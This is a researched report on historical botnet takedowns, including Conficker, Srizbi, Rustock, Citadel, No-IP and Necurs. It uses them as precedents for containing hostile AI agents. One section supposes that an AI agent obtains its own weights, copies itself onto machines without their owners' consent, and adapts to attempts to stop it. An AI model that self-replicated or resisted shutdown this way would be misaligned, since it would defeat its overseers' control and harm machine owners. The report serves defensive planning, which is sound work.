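# Botnet and malware takedowns as precedents for containing hostile AI agents

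## How a botnet is controlled and what a takedown tries to do

A botnet is a set of infected computers that take instructions from someone other than their owners, usually without the owners' knowledge. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal passwords and knock websites offline. Since 2008, coalitions of companies, domain registries, courts and police have repeatedly tried to shut down the largest ones.

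Each infected machine is a bot, and the person or group that runs the network is its operator. In the most common design, the bots contact a control server for instructions and updates. The bots in a peer-to-peer botnet pass instructions to one another without a control server. Many machines join a botnet through a loader, which is malware that installs other malware, often for paying customers. Defenders' basic tool is the sinkhole, a server to which they redirect the bots' traffic. This lets them count the bots and stops the operator from reaching them.

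### How a machine becomes a bot

Malware commonly infects machines in a few ways. A worm searches the network for machines with a software flaw and copies itself onto them without a user's help. A Trojan horse looks like legitimate software, and the user installs it. Spam carries malicious attachments or links to malicious websites. *Botnets*, a 2011 survey by ENISA, the European Union's network security agency, describes how an operator can use one infection to improve the odds of recruiting more machines, by stealing the password to an email account and writing to everyone in its address book.

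Many bots also carry a rootkit, a set of tools that hides the malware's processes and keeps them running. The new bot then contacts a control server or other infected machines, and the operator can use it from then on.

### How bots find their instructions

This contact is typically the operator's only way to control the bots, so most of the technical contest between operators and defenders is over how a bot locates its instructions.

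The simplest way for a bot to find its control server is a fixed numerical address inside the malware. This is also the easiest method to defeat, because the hosting company can disconnect the machine at that address. Operators therefore prefer domain names. The bot looks up a name in the domain name system, the internet's directory, and receives the server's current address. If the server disappears, the operator rents another and points the same name at it. Something like this happened after internet providers cut off McColo, a hosting company that served mostly criminals. According to *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013), spam fell by about two-thirds, then climbed back to its old level as the botnets moved to other hosts. A variant known as fast flux also hides the server. Each lookup returns a rapidly changing list of bots, which forward the traffic to the hidden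 server.

Defenders can respond by blocking the name. To make that harder, some malware contains a domain generation algorithm, code that computes a new list of internet names each day where the bots look for instructions. The algorithm starts from information that both the bots and the operator can see, such as the date, so both get the same list. Defenders have to block every name on the list, because the operator needs to register only one. Later variants of the Conficker worm computed 50,000 names a day. Defenders can work out the names in advance if the list depends on the date, but some malware has instead used Twitter's trending topics, which nobody can predict.

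In a peer-to-peer botnet, the operator sends a command or an update to any one bot. When two bots make contact, they compare version numbers and the one with the older version updates itself, which spreads the change through the network. ENISA notes that commands travel slowly in this design. However, defenders have no central server to attack, and they find it very hard to tell where a command entered the network.

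Some malware combines these methods. The SpamThru botnet used central servers and kept a peer-to-peer channel in reserve. A takedown that cuts the main channel but overlooks the reserve has no lasting effect. Nadji and colleagues therefore built a system that runs a malware sample, makes its control server appear to be offline, and records what the sample tries next. They applied it to 45 botnets active at the time and judged that defenders could probably disable 42 of them through domain names alone. Nobody had yet attempted these takedowns, but the estimate suggests that most operators in 2013 had not adopted the more robust designs, which are much harder to build and manage than a botnet that relies on domain names.

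### How operators earn money

Most botnets are run to make money. Operators collect passwords for banks, shops and email accounts, which they use or sell. They also send spam for advertisers; estimates from around 2010 put spam at 80 to 90 per cent of all email. In click fraud, bots load web pages and click on advertisements, and the advertiser pays for clicks that no customer made. Operators also extort money by directing thousands of bots at a website until it stops responding, an attack known as distributed denial of service. They often targeted gambling sites around the time of the Super Bowl, when an hour offline cost the sites a lot of money.

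Different people do different parts of the work. Developers write the malware and sell it as a kit, sometimes with updates and telephone support, and the buyer needs little technical skill. The ZeuS kit came with a graphical control panel. By 2020, botnets were available as ready-to-use, self-service products, according to ENISA's *Botnet* (2020). In pay-per-install, an operator installs other people's software on his bots for a fee. An operator who loses his botnet in a takedown can therefore buy a new stock of infected machines from such a supplier.

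### The steps of a takedown

A takedown is a planned operation to take control of a botnet or malware service away from its operator. It has seven steps in outline, though real operations often skip some or run several at once.

1. Detect the botnet and map it. Analysts can start from one known control name, look up the addresses it has pointed to, and then find the other names that have pointed to the same addresses. Names are cheap and servers less so, which is why operators reuse servers and leave a trail.

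2. Analyse the code. Researchers take the malware apart to learn how the bots find instructions and what they do when the main channel fails. For a botnet with generated names, they have to reconstruct the algorithm.

3. Assemble those who control the relevant infrastructure. These are the registries that run endings such as .com, the registrars that sell individual names, hosting companies, internet providers and police. The 2009 operation against Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, needed registrars, security specialists and police in several countries.

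4. Obtain authority. A company may act under its own terms of service, but seizing someone else's names or servers generally takes a court order or a warrant. Mistakes have victims. Before the 2016 takedown of Avalanche, a criminal hosting service, investigators had to sort through the generated names in advance, because some might by coincidence belong to legitimate websites. Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues (2020), in *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints*, treat that sorting as a research problem in its own right.

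5. Cut the control channel. Defenders redirect the names to a sinkhole, disconnect the servers or physically seize them. Police took the last course against DNSChanger, malware that had altered the settings of some 300,000 computers so that lookups went to the criminals' own directory servers.

6. Clean the machines. Remediation means removing the malware and closing the hole it came through.

7. Pursue the operators. In December 2024, during a campaign against booters (websites that sell denial-of-service attacks), police seized 27 services, arrested three operators and identified 300 users for further action. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) describes the groundwork for an earlier round of the same campaign, in which investigators made test purchases to establish that the services really sold attacks.

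Defenders cut the control channel before cleaning infected machines because the machines number in the hundreds of thousands or millions, differ from one another, and have owners who do not keep them clean. The control channel is far smaller, but defenders can lose it again after taking it. Mariposa's operators, for example, got their domain names back by bribing a registrar.

### The Morris worm and the first response team

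In 1988 there was nobody to carry out the third step on the internet. On 2 November a graduate student's program, later known as the Morris worm, began copying itself between university and government computers using flaws in two common programs, guessed passwords, and trusted logins between machines on a local network. By the next morning it had infected machines at most of the major American research centres. It destroyed no files, but it took up so much processing time that machines became unusable.

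Many sites disconnected from the network, which protected them but also cut them off from news of the repairs. A warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Two scientists at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended up coordinating the response, while researchers at Berkeley, MIT and Utah analyzed the worm. By the evening of 4 November most sites had removed it. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that users had not known whom to tell about the worm or who was responsible for stopping it.

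DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November. Its coordination centre, later the CERT Coordination Center, had five staff and more than a hundred specialists on call. It could recommend measures but not order them. Many other response teams followed, and in 1990 they gained a common forum, FIRST. These teams began the work of persuading independent infrastructure owners to act together, which takes up much of the time in a modern takedown.

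### Speed, completeness and return

Operations as different as these can be compared by speed, completeness and return. Speed is the time from first detection of a threat to the action against it. Completeness is the share of control channels, servers or infected machines that an operation removes. Return is renewed activity by the same operators or the same code after a takedown.

Patches for both software flaws used by the Morris worm were published just over a day after the first reports. The completeness of the response is harder to judge than its speed, because nobody knew how many machines the worm had infected. The press figure of 6,000 apparently came from an MIT estimate that the worm had reached a tenth of MIT's own machines, which someone then scaled up to the whole network. GAO reported that a Harvard researcher who questioned users put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. Botnets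 are also hard to count, so readers of any percentage need to know what total it is based on.

Suppose that a security company discovers a botnet of 100,000 machines on 1 March. On 1 September, 184 days later, a coalition takes over the domain name that the bots use and points it at a sinkhole. The coalition does not know that 5,000 of the bots run a newer version of the malware that uses a different domain name. Over the next 90 days, owners clean 40,000 machines, the same proportion of each version, and no new machines are infected. Then someone forgets to renew the seized name, and the botnet's operator buys it.

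| | Infected machines | Under the operator's control | Held by the sinkhole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the takedown | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Day of the takedown | 100,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Ninety days later | 60,000 | 3,000 | 57,000 |
| After the name lapses | 60,000 | 60,000 | 0 |

On the day of the takedown, completeness is 95 per cent if measured by machines cut off from the operator, but zero if measured by machines cleaned. The rest of the internet benefits immediately, because 95,000 machines stop sending spam and attacking websites. The owners' computers, however, still have the malware and the security hole it came through, and the operator could regain most of his botnet if a single domain registration lapsed.

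Cleaning infected machines without cutting off the operator's control leaves him able to rebuild the botnet. If owners had cleaned 95,000 machines while the control server kept running, the operator would still have had 5,000 working bots, his server and his code. He could have rebuilt the network by reinfecting unpatched machines or buying new ones. Publishing a fix also doesn't protect a machine until someone installs it. Weeks after the Morris worm, intruders entered a computer at the Mitre Corporation through a flaw that Berkeley had issued a fix for in October. Mitre had installed the fix on many of its computers, but not on that one.

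### Botnets and hostile agents

An autonomous agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps with tools, without a person directing each one. A hostile agent is one that attacks or resists others' systems, whether or not a person directed it to. Agents have already carried out most of the steps in some attacks on real networks, but the comparison with botnets rests mainly on the possibility that they might spread by copying themselves. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. An agent that obtained its own weights could start copies of itself on machines without their owners' consent. Defenders would then face many copies under many jurisdictions, with no single place to switch them off, roughly as they do with a peer-to-peer botnet.

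The comparison is most doubtful at the control channel. A bot cut off from its operator can do only what its programmers built in, and analysts can find that out from the code. An agent that plans for itself might carry on without instructions and change its methods after each attempt to stop it, so a sinkhole could leave it fully active. In this respect it would be more like the Morris worm, which defenders had to remove machine by machine. There may also be no operator to arrest. On the other hand, a large AI model needs expensive hardware or an account with a company that runs the model for customers, whereas ordinary malware can run unnoticed on an old home computer. A data centre can disconnect the hardware, and the company can close the account. How far this helps defenders depends on how much computing power a capable agent needs and whether the people who control that power can tell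 what is running on it.

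## Blocking domain names in advance: the Conficker Working Group

Defenders who can predict the domain names a botnet will generate can register them before the operator does. FireEye, an American security company, tried this in November 2008 against Srizbi, then one of the world's largest sources of spam. It kept this up for about two weeks, but the effort failed. Many of the people who watched it took part a few months later in a much larger attempt against the Conficker worm.

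### Srizbi

Srizbi's control servers were at McColo, the hosting company whose two internet providers cut it off on 11 November 2008. A week later, FireEye (2008) had counted more than 450,000 internet addresses from which bots were still trying to reach the disconnected servers. Providers reassign addresses among their customers, so one machine can appear under several. *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) instead identified Srizbi bots by an unusual feature of their network traffic, and counted how many sent mail to the University of Wisconsin and how many sent mail to a company in Tokyo on the same day. If bots choose their targets independently, the total is the product of the two counts divided by the number of bots seen at both places. This gave 210,000 to 275,000 active bots a day in April 2008. Srizbi sent 30 to 45 per cent of the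 Tokyo company's spam that spring and summer but only 11 to 15 per cent of Wisconsin's, so worldwide figures depend a good deal on where one counts.

The malware had a fallback in case it lost its servers. Every 72 hours it computed four new domain names and tried them in turn, according to Krebs (2009), *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm*, in the Washington Post. FireEye worked out the algorithm and began buying the names. It had bought a couple of hundred when it decided it could not afford to continue, Keizer (2008) reported in *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming*. Four names every three days is only about 20 in two weeks, so FireEye was presumably buying well ahead or covering several versions of the bot. On 25 November, a day after FireEye stopped, the operators registered the next set of names and pointed them at new control servers in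 Estonia.

Some 100,000 Srizbi bots were able to connect to their operators' servers for about 13 hours, according to The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008). The operators updated the malware and sent out a spam template in Russian, probably as a test. Then an Estonian provider disconnected the servers.

FireEye had lost the contest over domain names, but the operators did not get their old botnet back. Mori and colleagues found that Srizbi's share of the Tokyo company's spam was between 2 and 8 per cent in early 2009, and that only a newer, less widespread version of the malware had returned. Microsoft then added Srizbi to its Windows malware removal tool, and eWeek credited that update with ending the comeback. The operators reportedly moved on to another botnet, Xarvester. It is hard to say how much FireEye's two weeks of registrations contributed to Srizbi's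 decline, since the Estonian disconnection and Microsoft's update both came afterwards. Fengmin Gong of FireEye told Keizer that the registrations were only meant to gain time for cleaning the infected machines.

### Conficker's first two versions

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft published an urgent patch for a Windows flaw that let an attacker run code on a machine over the network, with no action by its user. On 21 November, a worm that used the flaw began to spread. SRI International, a Californian research institute, watches a block of internet addresses for such activity. About 3,000 infected machines an hour probed those addresses for most of 20 November, which was roughly the usual level. By nine the next morning, the rate was 115,000 an hour. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January.

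These figures come from The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security that draws on interviews with 15 participants. The history refers to the worm's author in the singular, although nobody knew whether one person or several had written the worm.

The first version, Conficker A, computed 250 domain names a day under five endings (.com, .net, .org, .info and .biz) and tried them every three hours. Registering one of them was enough to reach every bot that was switched on. The worm did nothing else of note, such as sending spam or stealing passwords. Much of the alarm arose because its author could later use it for anything.

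A rival criminal could also have registered one of the names and hijacked the bots, so the worm's author programmed them to accept new code only if it was digitally signed with the author's private key. As a result, the defenders could not use a sinkhole to order the bots to delete the worm.

Conficker B followed on 29 December. It added three domain endings, including China's .cn, and spread through weak passwords and USB sticks as well as the original flaw. It also switched off common antivirus programs. Its author was evidently watching the defenders. Conficker A had fetched a file from a public website to work out which country a machine was in. Researchers cut off access to that file, which may have slowed the worm's spread, and version B had the file built in.

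Researchers had begun registering names in November, mainly to estimate how many machines had the worm. At SRI, Phillip Porras and his team found that they could easily list future names by setting the clock forward on an infected laboratory computer and recording the names it looked up. By January the security firm Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day, 250 for each version, at its own expense. FireEye had given up after registering a couple of hundred in total. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), by a security technologist at ICANN, reports that other companies began to contribute money but that those involved still judged the arrangement "fundamentally unsustainable".

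### Who had to agree

ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the domain name system, has contracts with the registries that run the general domain endings. In January 2009, those contracts hindered efforts to block Conficker's domain names in advance. They imposed a fee for each registered name, and they barred the registries for .com, .net and .org from setting names aside on their own initiative, even gibberish names that only a worm would look up.

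On 28 January the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks botnets, set up a mailing list for people working on Conficker. The same day Support Intelligence asked ICANN for help with its costs. T.J. Campana of Microsoft approached Rodney Joffe of Neustar, the company that ran .biz, and Joffe asked ICANN to waive its fee. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed. It also let the registries withhold Conficker's names from sale, so they could block a name without anyone having to buy it. This removed the expense that had stopped FireEye.

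The main participants met in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February, during a conference on threats to the domain name system. ICANN's managers and lawyers attended, along with the FBI, Microsoft and several researchers. Verisign, Neustar and Afilias, the registries that together managed all five domain endings used by Conficker A, also attended. They agreed that researchers would compute the lists of domain names and each registry would block the names under its own endings.

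Version B's list also included names under .cn, and blocking those required the consent of the Chinese registry, which has close ties to the government. The group expected difficulty and put some effort into its request, but the Chinese authorities agreed quickly once a public holiday was over. Some of the analysts involved said the authorities even took over names already registered to other people, without first checking who those people were. The authorities kept the resulting sinkhole data in China, and attempts to share it with the Americans caused friction.

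On 12 February, 83 days after the worm first appeared, the coalition announced itself as the Conficker Working Group, and Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's author. By then the group had registered every domain name the worm would generate over the next ten days.

The group had no budget, no legal powers and no paid staff. About a dozen people made the main decisions by consensus, led first by Campana and later by Joffe. By late March the mailing list had at least 300 members, and some suspected that the worm's author was reading it. The group therefore split into smaller teams for malware analysis, name registration, sinkhole data, clean-up and press relations. Competing companies were reluctant to share data on infected machines, because another member could use it to sell clean-up services. They agreed to store it at Georgia Tech,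 which most of them regarded as neutral.

Much of the group's daily work was checking names that already had owners. Southwest Airlines owned one that millions of bots were due to contact on 13 March, which might have overwhelmed its website. The airline redirected the name to one of the group's sinkholes. Where the group could not confirm that an owner was legitimate, the registry or registrar took the name down. A few owners complained that this was a mistake and got their sites back promptly. The Rendon Group concedes that some might question whether private companies should do this without any regulator, but considers it essential to containing the botnet.

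### How the author responded

| Version | First seen | Names computed per day | Endings | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 | 5 | |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | 8 | Spreads by USB stick and weak passwords |
| B++ | 16 February 2009 | 250 | 8 | Can receive updates without a domain name |
| C | 4 March 2009 | 50,000, from 1 April | 110 | Peer-to-peer updates |
| E | 7 April 2009 | | | Installs other malware on C machines |

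The Rendon Group gives slightly different details in some places: 20 February for B++, late February for C, 8 April for E, and 116 domain endings instead of 110. Microsoft labels the versions differently, and its "D" is the table's C.

B++ appeared four days after the public announcement. Version C, a more thorough response, raised the number of domain names from 250 to 50,000 a day and spread them over more than 100 top-level domains, most of them belonging to individual countries. SRI International, which analyzed this version, thought the new scheme might be "a direct retort" to the blocking.

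SRI had published that analysis by 8 March. The code showed that the new list would come into use on 1 April, so the defenders knew they had 24 days. Everything else they did depended on the analysis, because without the algorithm they would have had no lists to send to the registries. Several participants told the Rendon Group that if the analysis had taken six months, it would have come far too late.

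ICANN now had to reach more than 100 country registries, which it had never tried to do in an emergency. Some of its contact details were out of date. It sent each registry a briefing and a tailored list of names. Some replied that they would need a court order or had to consult their national rules first, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The vast majority eventually cooperated. It helped that companies such as Afilias, which was already a member of the group, ran the technical side of the registries for about a dozen countries.

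Meanwhile, the group still had to block the names on the older lists every day. On 5 March some machines upgraded themselves to version C. On 10 and 17 March the group failed to register two names by one account and three by another, mainly because of human error in preparing the lists, and more machines upgraded. "We've lost the battle from a/b to c," one member wrote on 19 March. Nearly a million computers eventually moved to the new version. The two older versions generated about 24,000 names between the announcement and the end of March. The group blocked roughly 99.99 per cent of them but still let through a major update.

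Nothing happened on 1 April, despite weeks of alarm in the press. A week later the author used the peer-to-peer channel to send version E to machines that had C. Version E installed a spam program called Waledac and a fake antivirus product that pressed users to pay for it, then deleted itself on 3 May. Other people had written Waledac, so Conficker's author had probably rented out access to the botnet. The Rendon Group, writing in mid-2010, knew of no further activity by the author.

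### The arithmetic of 50,000 names

According to Symantec, each version C bot looked for instructions once a day, trying its own random 500 names from the list of 50,000. A bot therefore had a 1 in 100 chance of trying any given name. If the author held k names on one day, the chance that a bot missed all of them was about 0.99^k, so the author reached a share of about 1 − 0.99^k of the bots.

| Names the author holds | Share of the list blocked | Share of bots reached that day |
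|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.998% | 1% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 63% |
| 500 | 99% | 99% |

Failing to block a single name was therefore much less serious than with versions A and B, where one name was enough to reach every bot. At version C's peak, when the sinkholes recorded over a million IP addresses, one name would have reached roughly 10,000 machines on the first day. If the author had had one unblocked name available every day, half the bots would have reached one after about ten weeks.

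The defenders' larger problem was that they needed almost every registry to cooperate. If the names were spread evenly, each of the 110 domain endings had about 455 of them a day. Conficker's author could have reached about 99 per cent of the bots through a single ending if its registry had refused to help. The Rendon Group reports that the working group blocked all of the names on 1 April, but also that a few country registries said their national rules did not allow what it had asked. These statements are hard to reconcile, but if any names were left unblocked that day, Conficker's author did not use them.

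Blocking also made much more work for the defenders than for the worm's author. The author could multiply the list by changing the code, while each new domain ending gave the defenders another organisation to find and persuade. Piscitello wrote of blocking names at the registries that "the measure does not scale". But the author had to register about 100 names to reach most of the bots in a day, and a registration can leave a trail. By February 2009, according to Krebs, the FBI was investigating people who had recently registered names on the worm's list.

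Blocking domain names did not affect Conficker's peer-to-peer channel, which did not depend on them. SRI International noted that defenders had no comparable way to interfere with that channel. The channel also made any gap in the blocking more dangerous, because the 1 per cent of bots that found an open name could have passed the update to others. Some members of the Working Group came to believe that the 50,000 names were a decoy meant to use up their time.

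### How much the blocking achieved

All but one of the people the Rendon Group interviewed considered the effort at least a qualified success at slowing the worm and keeping its author from using the botnet for a major attack. They were judging their own work, and they and other core members reviewed the draft before publication. The account still includes considerable criticism, and its main claim is at least consistent with events, since one of the largest botnets of its time did far less damage than a botnet that size could have done.

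It is less certain that the blocking was the reason. The Rendon Group remarks that Conficker's author did not seem to have tried very hard. Several people it interviewed thought that a determined author would have found a mistake in the registrations and exploited it, as happened in March. The publicity may have frightened the author off. Some suspected that the botnet was a distraction from other malware.

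The evidence that blocking worked is strongest for the machines that stayed on versions A and B, which were most of the infected machines. These versions had no peer-to-peer channel, so an update had to come through one of the daily domain names, and after March the group knew of no name that it had failed to block. The evidence is weak for version C, because the author delivered version E to those machines a week after the most elaborate blocking effort yet attempted. The author then stopped, for reasons no outsider could determine.

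The effort also had no obvious end. By 2010 the group had blocked several million names and was registering them months in advance. Some country registries had announced they would stop blocking version C's names, because the work took time and money and might conflict with their national law. The group's members, many of whom had other full-time jobs, complained of exhaustion. Several said they should have prepared for a long campaign from the start, and that two or three paid staff might have prevented some of the errors. One member said that the security community had already failed to handle two such threats at once, and that the ZeuS malware had grown so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

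The US government played a small part. It had funded SRI's research, and officials followed the mailing lists, but most members felt that information flowed only towards the government. Staff from US-CERT, the government's response team, joined the list in mid-March, about six weeks after it began. The reward did not lead to a quick arrest. In *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating*, the security writer Cluley knew of no payment and believed that the worm's creators were still at large.

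### The machines that stayed infected

Members of the group used phrases such as "absolute failure" to describe the effort to clean infected computers. In late 2009 the sinkholes recorded about six million IP addresses with versions A and B, from which the group estimated that between five and thirteen million computers were infected. The range is wide partly because many computers can share one address. Version C, by contrast, fell from more than a million addresses in April to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December.

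Microsoft had released a Conficker removal tool on 11 January 2009, and The Honeynet Project, a group of volunteer researchers, offered another, along with a program that protected cleaned machines against reinfection. But the owners of infected computers were hard to reach. Conficker used little computing power and showed no advertisements, so most people had no reason to suspect it. It also blocked the websites of antivirus companies, and an infected USB stick could reinfect a cleaned computer. Pirated copies of Windows were common in many of the countries with the most infections, and their users were less likely to install patches. One Working Group member made a web page that showed people whether their computer had the worm, and two large South Korean portals used a version of it. The Working Group set up its cleaning team only after the rush before 1 April, and it had neither the authority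 nor the money to do much.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found from sinkhole records that nearly a million machines still had the worm six years after the sinkholing. At about the same time, DomainTools put the usual count at more than 700,000 addresses. By then several countries, including Germany, Australia and Ireland, had opened national centres to help people clean their computers. Asghari and colleagues found no effect from these centres on the rate of Conficker clean-up. General technical development and the use of unlicensed software explained much of the variation between countries.

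The researchers suggest that some internet providers saw no need to clean up a botnet that nobody controlled any more. If so, the success of the blocking may have made the cleanup harder to justify. But the machines still infected were vulnerable to other attackers. About 284,000 of them were also part of GameOver Zeus, a separate botnet, according to The Register (2015).

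## Court orders: how Microsoft seized botnet infrastructure

When ICANN asked country registries to block Conficker's domain names, some wanted a court order first. In 2010 Microsoft began to obtain such orders against other botnets. It sued the operators in American civil courts for the harm their malware had done to the company, and asked judges for control of the botnets' domain names and servers. By October 2020 its Digital Crimes Unit had taken part in 23 disruptions of malware and state-backed hacking, according to Microsoft's *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020).

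### How the procedure works

Botnet operators are usually anonymous, but American courts let a plaintiff sue unidentified people as "John Does". Shadowserver's *Has the Sun Set on the Necurs Botnet* explains that the plaintiff can proceed if it can show damage.

The plaintiff must also state which laws the operators broke. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows victims of unauthorised access to sue, and trademark law applies when spam or malware misuses a company's name. In its 2012 case against ZeuS, Microsoft added a claim under the racketeering statute, which let it sue many operators using the same code together. In its 2020 case against TrickBot, it claimed for the first time that malware had infringed its copyright in software code. Microsoft expected this argument to be useful abroad because more countries have copyright laws than computer-crime laws.

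Along with its complaint, Microsoft asks for a temporary restraining order, which the judge can grant without notifying the defendants. The papers stay sealed until the seizure. Richard Boscovich, a Microsoft lawyer who had spent almost 18 years at the US Justice Department, told Krebs on Security (2012) that the company has to show harm so immediate that "we can't even give the other side notice". It also puts up a cash bond in case it harms someone by mistake. In the ZeuS operation, several legitimate websites went offline for up to three hours. Boscovich said criminals had been using them without their owners' knowledge.

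Secrecy matters because a botnet operator who learns of the suit can move to servers that the order does not name. Boscovich also did not tell most outside researchers about the operation. If dozens of people knew, he said, a judge might ask whether the operators knew too, and then there would be no reason to deny them a hearing.

Microsoft then has registries and hosting companies carry out the order at the same time. Bots take updates from any control server that still works, so an operator left with one server could use it to send the bots the addresses of new servers.

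A restraining order of this kind normally expires after two weeks unless the court extends it. The court holds a hearing at which the operators may object, though AFP's *Microsoft uses law to cripple hacker spam network* (2010) described it as unlikely that any would come to court to reclaim their bots. If nobody appears, the company can ask for a default judgment and a permanent injunction.

### Waledac and Rustock

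Microsoft first used the procedure against Waledac, the spam program that Conficker's author had installed on some of his machines. After months of investigation, the company obtained an order from a federal court in Virginia on 22 February 2010. The order forced VeriSign, the registry for .com, to cut off 277 domain names (Martin, 2010, *Microsoft tackles Waledac*).

Three days into the Waledac operation, Microsoft's lawyer Cranton (2010) wrote in *Cracking Down on Botnets* that it had cut the connections to the vast majority of infected computers. iTnews' *Waledac takedown severed 100,00 computers from network* put the number of disconnected computers at almost 100,000. Microsoft estimated that the botnet had "hundreds of thousands" of computers, but this may have included machines that were no longer active. The court order could not reach Waledac's peer-to-peer channel, so Microsoft used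 separate technical measures to weaken it. Cranton acknowledged that the computers still had the malware.

The bots in Rustock, the main source of spam worldwide in early 2011, contacted fixed numerical addresses, so there were no domain names to seize. Microsoft wanted the machines at those addresses, partly to find the templates the bots used to write their spam. Boscovich told Krebs on Security (2011) that the legal remedy used against Waledac gave no authority to take physical property. The Lanham Act, the American trademark statute, allowed such seizures. Rustock's spam misused Microsoft's trademarks in lottery scams and advertised pills as Viagra, and the drug company Pfizer supplied evidence from its own test purchases.

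In March 2011, US Marshals and Microsoft staff went to five hosting companies in seven American cities and seized servers that controlled the Rustock botnet. According to Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011), the servers were physically seized to prevent the botnet from moving quickly to new infrastructure. Dutch police raided the site of another server at the same time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft and US feds shut down giant spamming operation*. The hosts had no warning. eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown* (2011) reported Microsoft figures showing that the number of infected machines had nearly halved by July. Rustock was well suited to this procedure because its control servers were at known addresses in countries that cooperated.

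### Citadel and the researchers' sinkholes

Citadel was malware that recorded keystrokes to steal banking passwords. Criminals had used it to build more than 1,400 botnets. On 5 June 2013, Microsoft and US Marshals seized servers at data centres in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, while registrars and response teams in 87 countries redirected domain names (Lemos, 2013, *Microsoft, FBI Shutter Citadel Botnets Seeking to End $500M Crime Spree*).

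About two weeks later, Microsoft announced that it had freed at least two million computers and severed most of the botnets it had targeted. The freed computers still had the malware, but they now contacted Microsoft's sinkhole. In the week from 9 June, the sinkhole recorded nearly 1.3 million addresses. The American order covered only infrastructure in the United States, and foreign partners dealt with the rest. The security firm Sophos checked 72 Citadel control servers and found that more than half were missing from Microsoft's list (TimW, 2013, *Microsofts botnet take down criticised*). Microsoft's claim and Sophos's finding could both be true if many Citadel botnets were not among the operation's targets.

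Microsoft seized more than 4,000 domain names, but nearly 1,000 of them already pointed to other researchers' sinkholes. The Register's *Microsoft borks botnet takedown in Citadel snafu* (2013) reports that over 300 belonged to abuse.ch, a Swiss site that tracks malware. Shadowserver had been using abuse.ch's data to tell network owners which of their machines had Citadel. The seizure stopped those reports, interrupting the cleanup of machines that the botnet's operators no longer controlled. Microsoft had made the same mistake with ZeuS a year earlier, and abuse.ch had then set up a private register of sinkholes to prevent a repeat. Microsoft replied that it was working to get its data to Shadowserver and other researchers quickly.

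Microsoft's server also sent the bots a new configuration file, which unblocked antivirus companies' websites and replaced the malware's backup control addresses with Microsoft's own. The change probably helped the machines' owners, but nobody had asked them, and abuse.ch's researcher warned that it might be illegal in many countries. Germany had more infected machines than any other country, and an American court probably could not authorise changes to machines there.

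### No-IP

Dynamic DNS services give a stable name to a customer whose numerical address keeps changing, such as someone running a camera or a small website from home. Malware operators also use them for their control servers. In 2014 Microsoft acted against malware called Bladabindi and Jenxcus, which relied on names from No-IP, a service run by Vitalwerks.

A Nevada court granted the order on 26 June, according to *Microsoft Seized No-IP Domains, Millions dynamic DNS users affected* (Paganini, 2014). Four days later Microsoft took over 23 of No-IP's domains, each of which held many customers' hostnames. It intended to filter out the malicious traffic and let the rest through, but its system failed. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* reported that nearly five million hostnames went offline and 1.8 million customers lost service. The last of them got service back after nearly a week,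 according to *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014).

A No-IP representative told Krebs on Security (2014) that only about 2,000 of the names on Microsoft's list were still active that Monday morning. She said four million names had gone offline, which would mean about 2,000 legitimate names for every malicious one. Both figures come from No-IP, the injured party, but Microsoft did apologise to No-IP's customers.

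Microsoft had told the court that No-IP consistently failed to deal with abuse. No-IP replied that it first heard of Microsoft's concerns at 7 a.m. on 30 June, when someone came to its chief executive's home to serve the order. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, told Krebs on Security that No-IP had always been very responsive to researchers and police. The two sides settled on 9 July, and Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not been knowingly involved.

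The seizure also hurt criminals and spies. According to Threatpost, the security firm Kaspersky found that it affected at least a quarter of the advanced hacking groups the firm tracked. Secrecy stops a botnet operator from moving his servers before a seizure, but it had little use against No-IP, a legitimate intermediary. It also kept the judge from hearing from the only party that could have said how many customers shared those domains. No-IP might have disabled the 2,000 names itself if someone had sent it the list.

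### Necurs: names predicted 25 months ahead

Necurs was a botnet that sent spam and installed other criminals' malware. Researchers reconstructed its domain generation algorithms and computed 6.1 million names that the bots might try over the next 25 months. That is about 8,000 a day, far fewer than Conficker C's 50,000.

A federal court in New York issued the order on 5 March 2020. Microsoft's *New action to disrupt world’s largest online criminal network* says this followed eight years of tracking and planning. The order bound five registries in the United States. It could not bind foreign ones, so Shadowserver persuaded 22 country registries to block domain names voluntarily, much as ICANN had done for Conficker. The list also included about 86,000 names under .bit, which is recorded on a blockchain and has no registry to carry out an order.

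Microsoft and its partners had to register only about a thousand names a year, rather than millions, because they chose names so that every bot would try at least one each day and reach a sinkhole. This time the order exempted names belonging to legitimate security researchers, which should have prevented a repeat of the Citadel mistake.

In the first few days, Shadowserver saw about 155,000 infected addresses a day. The botnet largely disappeared after the operation, according to Dark Reading's *In the Fight Against Cybercrime, Takedowns Are Only Temporary*. However, it had been shrinking since its peak in 2016 and 2017, and criminals were already turning to a rival, Emotet, to distribute their malware. The takedown may have ended a botnet that its operators no longer cared much about.

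### TrickBot: replacing servers as fast as they fall

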